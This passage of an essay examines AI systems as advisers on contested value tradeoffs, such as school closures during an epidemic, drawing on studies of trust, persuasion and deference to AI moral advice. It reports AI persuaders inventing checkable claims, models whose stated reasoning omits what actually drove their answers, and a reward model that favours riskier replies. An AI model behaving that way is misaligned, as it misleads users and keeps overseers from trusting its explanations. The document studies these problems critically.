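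Little is public about how governments use these systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but does not specify what it worked on. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he used ChatGPT and a French rival for second opinions, for instance on what others had done. Asking for a second opinion is far less than letting an AI system decide how much schooling a life is worth, but the opinion can easily contain such a judgement.

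### Do people trust AI on moral questions?

Most people, when asked in the abstract, would rather not take moral advice from a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,604 participants read advice on moral dilemmas and rated the advisers. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it favoured the greatest total benefit even if one person had to suffer for it. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

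Pandemic advice that adds up life-years is broadly utilitarian. Whether this distrust keeps people from relying too much on such advice may depend on the stakes and the adviser's tone. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one when the stakes were high, particularly if it recommended a utilitarian tradeoff.

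Distrust also weakens once people read what AI systems write. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% preferred advice from a human expert. The second also read Appiah's answer and one by GPT-4, both labelled, and 53.2% preferred the human. The third read the same answers without labels, and 46.3% preferred the human.

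Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found a similar result with a later model, GPT-4o, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). Americans rated its advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison used 900 participants and 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly.

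These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may be responding to its style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes that criticism of an earlier experiment, in which people compared ChatGPT's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They also showed the answers to a small panel of academics and clergy, who chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, though only 11 panelists made this comparison. These results suggest that many people regard AI moral advice as expert once they have read it, but they don't establish whether the advice is right.

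Moral advice can also influence people who don't think they are relying on it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments for both sides on different occasions. Participants who read one of these answers leaned towards its advice, whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. They underestimated how much it had influenced them.

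### Does trust in a system's intelligence spread to its values?

None of those experiments tested whether an AI system's skill makes people trust its values. The nearest test comes from nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British, which Myers and Everett published in 2026 in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*

In one of the studies, participants read about either an AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. They gave ratings before and after reading that a scientific breakthrough had made the AI or the man much more intelligent. The instructions defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected the improved OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Their trust in it rose sharply (a standardised effect of 1.05), while their trust in Tom hardly changed (0.12).

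This is very close to the mistake at issue, since being better at reaching any goal gives no reason to expect kinder goals. A pilot study used an example closer to the pandemic, an AI that was either good or bad at a vaccine task. Participants who read about the AI that was good at the task expected it to be more moral and trusted it more. But vaccines save lives, which may have made the AI seem benevolent, so Myers and Everett described intelligence more generally in their later studies. In several of the studies, participants also expected a more intelligent AI to be more dangerous.

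The participants only read descriptions of imaginary systems. No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI system's real forecasting record and then measured whether they adopted its values.

Related research gives some reason to expect that people's trust in AI on one task will affect their trust in it on others, but doesn't show how much. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites evidence that people's early experience with a multi-purpose AI system shapes what they expect of it on later tasks. However, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) notes that the qualities that make people trust AI differ between healthcare, finance and law, so someone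 might trust a system's epidemic forecasts and still reject its advice on schooling.

Researchers could test this directly by telling all participants exactly what a school closure would do and giving them the same recommendation from an AI system. Half would read that the system's forecasting record was excellent, and half that it was mediocre. Since participants would already know the effects, the record should not change whether they agree with the recommendation, so any extra agreement in the first group would be misplaced trust.

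### Persuasion, and people who ask to be told

An AI system may not need a reputation to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many more points the AI moved them than each group of humans did.

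| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

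The researchers had told these systems to persuade, which an AI adviser's developer might never do. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again, typically ten months later. But fading over months would help little in an emergency, since SAGE changed its advice on schools in two days.

Other people hand over their value judgements without being persuaded to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude, from one week in December 2025, for users who left moral judgements to it. Claude is made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. A mild case would be someone who occasionally asked Claude's opinion, and a severe one someone who wrote that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

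Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. The researchers also looked for two related problems: distorted beliefs, and users letting Claude script important personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

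Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that conflicted with their own values, though people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so. The data don't show why users deferred. Some may have been impressed by Claude's accuracy on other subjects, while others may have been lonely or in distress.

### Where an AI adviser's weights come from

Ferguson's team stated in Report 9 that it had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. An AI adviser may weigh schooling against deaths in a way nobody has written down.

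Early systems were easier to understand. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she scored every possible response against four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that fitted her choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its weights reflected one person's judgment, but users could at least find out who that person was.

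Developers usually train an AI system on a vast amount of text and then on people's opinions of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by how likely raters are to prefer them, and the developer adjusts the system to produce answers that score highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends closing schools and 40% prefer one that recommends keeping them open. If training pushes hard enough towards the highest score, the system will recommend closure almost every time, and users will rarely see the minority's view.

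Raters may also reward a firm verdict over a careful list of options. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of the three problems. They also tested a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

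Researchers can detect how a system weighs some interests by giving it forced choices. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, models had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. On a scale where 0 means age makes no difference, people's preference for sparing the young measured 0.5, compared with 0.2 for most GPT-4o models. A city that used such a model in an epidemic that mostly killed old people might get advice that weighs age differently than its residents would.

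The weight a system gives to competing values can also change when its developer updates it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between versions. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their numbers are out of date. But a council that asked the same question before and after an update could still get different recommendations, even if the epidemic had not changed.

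The wording of a question can matter as much as the version of the model. A team including Maximilian Maier of University College London compared four language models with 285 Americans in the first of several experiments described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions, regardless of phrasing. Such a model would lean towards "no" whether someone asked "Should we close schools?" or "Should we keep schools open?", so the wording could determine which policy its answer supported.

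An adviser also needs a threshold for warning people. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the adviser should warn when the danger is more than 10% likely, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until the danger is more than 50% likely. A company might fear headlines about a missed outbreak more than complaints about a needless closure, and so prefer the lower threshold. Someone who reads only "schools may be unsafe" can't tell which threshold the system used.

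### A city asks whether to close its schools

Suppose a city council asks an AI adviser whether to close its schools for four weeks during an epidemic. The city has 100,000 pupils, 40,000 of them in secondary schools. The adviser forecasts 200 deaths if all schools stay open, 160 if secondary schools close and 150 if every school closes. Each person saved would live another ten years.

A normatively heavy answer could be, "Close all schools for four weeks. This is the safest option and should prevent about 50 deaths." Its forecast may be accurate. A normatively light answer could include a table.

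| Option | Expected deaths | Pupil-weeks lost | Best choice if a life-year is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all schools open | 200 | 0 | Less than 400 pupil-weeks |
| Close secondary schools | 160 | 160,000 | 400 to 2,400 pupil-weeks |
| Close all schools | 150 | 400,000 | More than 2,400 pupil-weeks |

Closing secondary schools saves 400 life-years, with 400 pupil-weeks of school lost for each. Closing primary schools as well saves only 100 more, with 2,400 pupil-weeks lost for each. The advice to close both is therefore right only if one life-year is worth a year of school for 60 children, and a council that followed it would have accepted that exchange without seeing it.

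The light answer should also give the uncertainty. If closing secondary schools might prevent between 20 and 60 deaths, the lower threshold in the table could be from about 270 to 800 pupil-weeks. The adviser should mention options it left out, such as closing bars or ventilating classrooms. It should also say that it counted life-years, because some council members may think every death should count the same.

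Council members might then tell the adviser that they value a life-year at about 1,000 pupil-weeks. With that figure, the adviser can answer "Close the secondary schools", and the council can explain to parents which value it chose.

### How an AI adviser differs from SAGE

SAGE advised ministers, who had to answer to Parliament and voters for how they used its advice. A parent who asks an AI adviser whether to send a child to school gets the answer directly. This is less troubling in one way, because parents have much more authority over their own family than an epidemiologist has over a country. But no official checks whether the adviser's forecast supports its advice. If tens of thousands of parents in a city ask the same system and keep their children at home, classrooms could empty without any decision by the council, and voters would have nobody to hold responsible.

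A few AI systems also advise very large numbers of people, so if one system weighs tradeoffs in an unusual way, it can affect many decisions at once. In 2020 Swedish, Danish and English officials made different choices about schools, and researchers learned a good deal from comparing the results. If all three governments had relied on the same AI adviser, they might have made the same choice, and researchers could not have made that comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern, that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their persuasive systems will argue for.

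It is also hard to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. The UK Inquiry could question Vallance and compare what he told it with the notes he wrote in 2020. An AI system can also explain its answer, but may omit what actually influenced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. This made the models more likely to choose the first option on the next question, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

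An AI adviser is in one respect easier to examine than any committee, because people can ask it the same question repeatedly. Hindustan Times reports that developers of AI forecasters already do this with past events, wiping the system's memory and changing the information it gets.

The council could use the same method to find a hidden weight. It would ask whether to close all schools if doing so prevented 10 deaths, then 20, then 30, and note when the advice changed. If the system first recommended closure at 40 deaths, it would be accepting a loss of 400,000 pupil-weeks to save 400 life-years, or 1,000 pupil-weeks for each life-year. The council could repeat the test many times, which nobody could have done with SAGE, and would need to vary the wording because a weight that changes with the phrasing is of little use.

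An AI adviser could also rank dozens of options under a hundred weightings within minutes, state the assumptions behind each ranking, and identify the options that never come first. SAGE had little time to do this. This weakens the argument that an emergency leaves no time for light advice. But nobody can read thousands of rankings, so someone would still have to choose which ones to show the council, and that choice could influence the decision as much as SAGE's shortlist did.

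### What developers tell their systems to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their systems should handle contested values. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not steer users towards an agenda. When a question has several serious answers, they should describe the main views fairly, without pretending that all have equal support. They should still say plainly that some things, such as slavery, are wrong.

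Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all have to serve people with very different moral and political views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinion on the most divisive ones. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

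Both sets of rules come close to calling for light advice. They are easiest to follow on a famous moral controversy such as abortion, because any system can recognise it as one. "Should we close the schools?" looks more like a technical question, so a system might answer it as it would a question about whether a vaccine works. The rules also describe how a company wants its systems to behave, which may differ from how those systems do behave. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now train systems partly on such documents, but that people's ratings are still central to training.

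Banning AI advisers from making recommendations would be a poor solution. A parent who has one evening to decide whether to send a child with asthma to school may reasonably want to know what the adviser would do. The adviser can tell her, as long as it also tells her how much value it placed on a week at school.

### Could a very capable system also be wiser?

An AI system that forecasts better than any epidemiologist may also better understand what matters. It could draw on more moral philosophy than any minister has read and notice consequences that people overlook. Some philosophers think that moral truths are discoverable and that anyone who understands them will want to act on them. If they are right, greater intelligence might well bring better values. Others defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.

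Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree more with people's moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to developers' work on safety training. If that is correct, a person who expects the better forecaster to have better values may often be right at present, but would be badly wrong about a powerful system whose developer had skipped that training. The two imaginary systems with identical forecasts show that forecasts alone can't establish a link between skill and good values, though one may exist.

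Agreeing with people's moral views does not make an AI adviser wise either. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would have to reproduce their mistakes, so its accuracy would not show that it understood maths. Similarly, a system might have predicted exactly which school closures the public would accept in 2020 and still had poor judgement about what was fair to children.

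Better evidence about whether to trust an AI system on moral questions would have to come from its value judgements. People could check whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its arguments still seem sound after criticism from those its advice would harm. They could also ask users years later whether they were still glad they had followed its advice. If a system did well on such tests, its moral views would deserve serious consideration, regardless of its forecasting record.

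An AI adviser would still have no authority to decide what goals a policy should serve. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* separates the question of whether an AI system's moral views are justified from the question of whether they are politically legitimate. Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", is just as hard for an AI adviser to answer. A council that closes schools on an AI adviser's recommendation owes parents a reason they can dispute. The council may use the adviser's argument, provided its members are willing to defend it as their own and to lose the next election over it.
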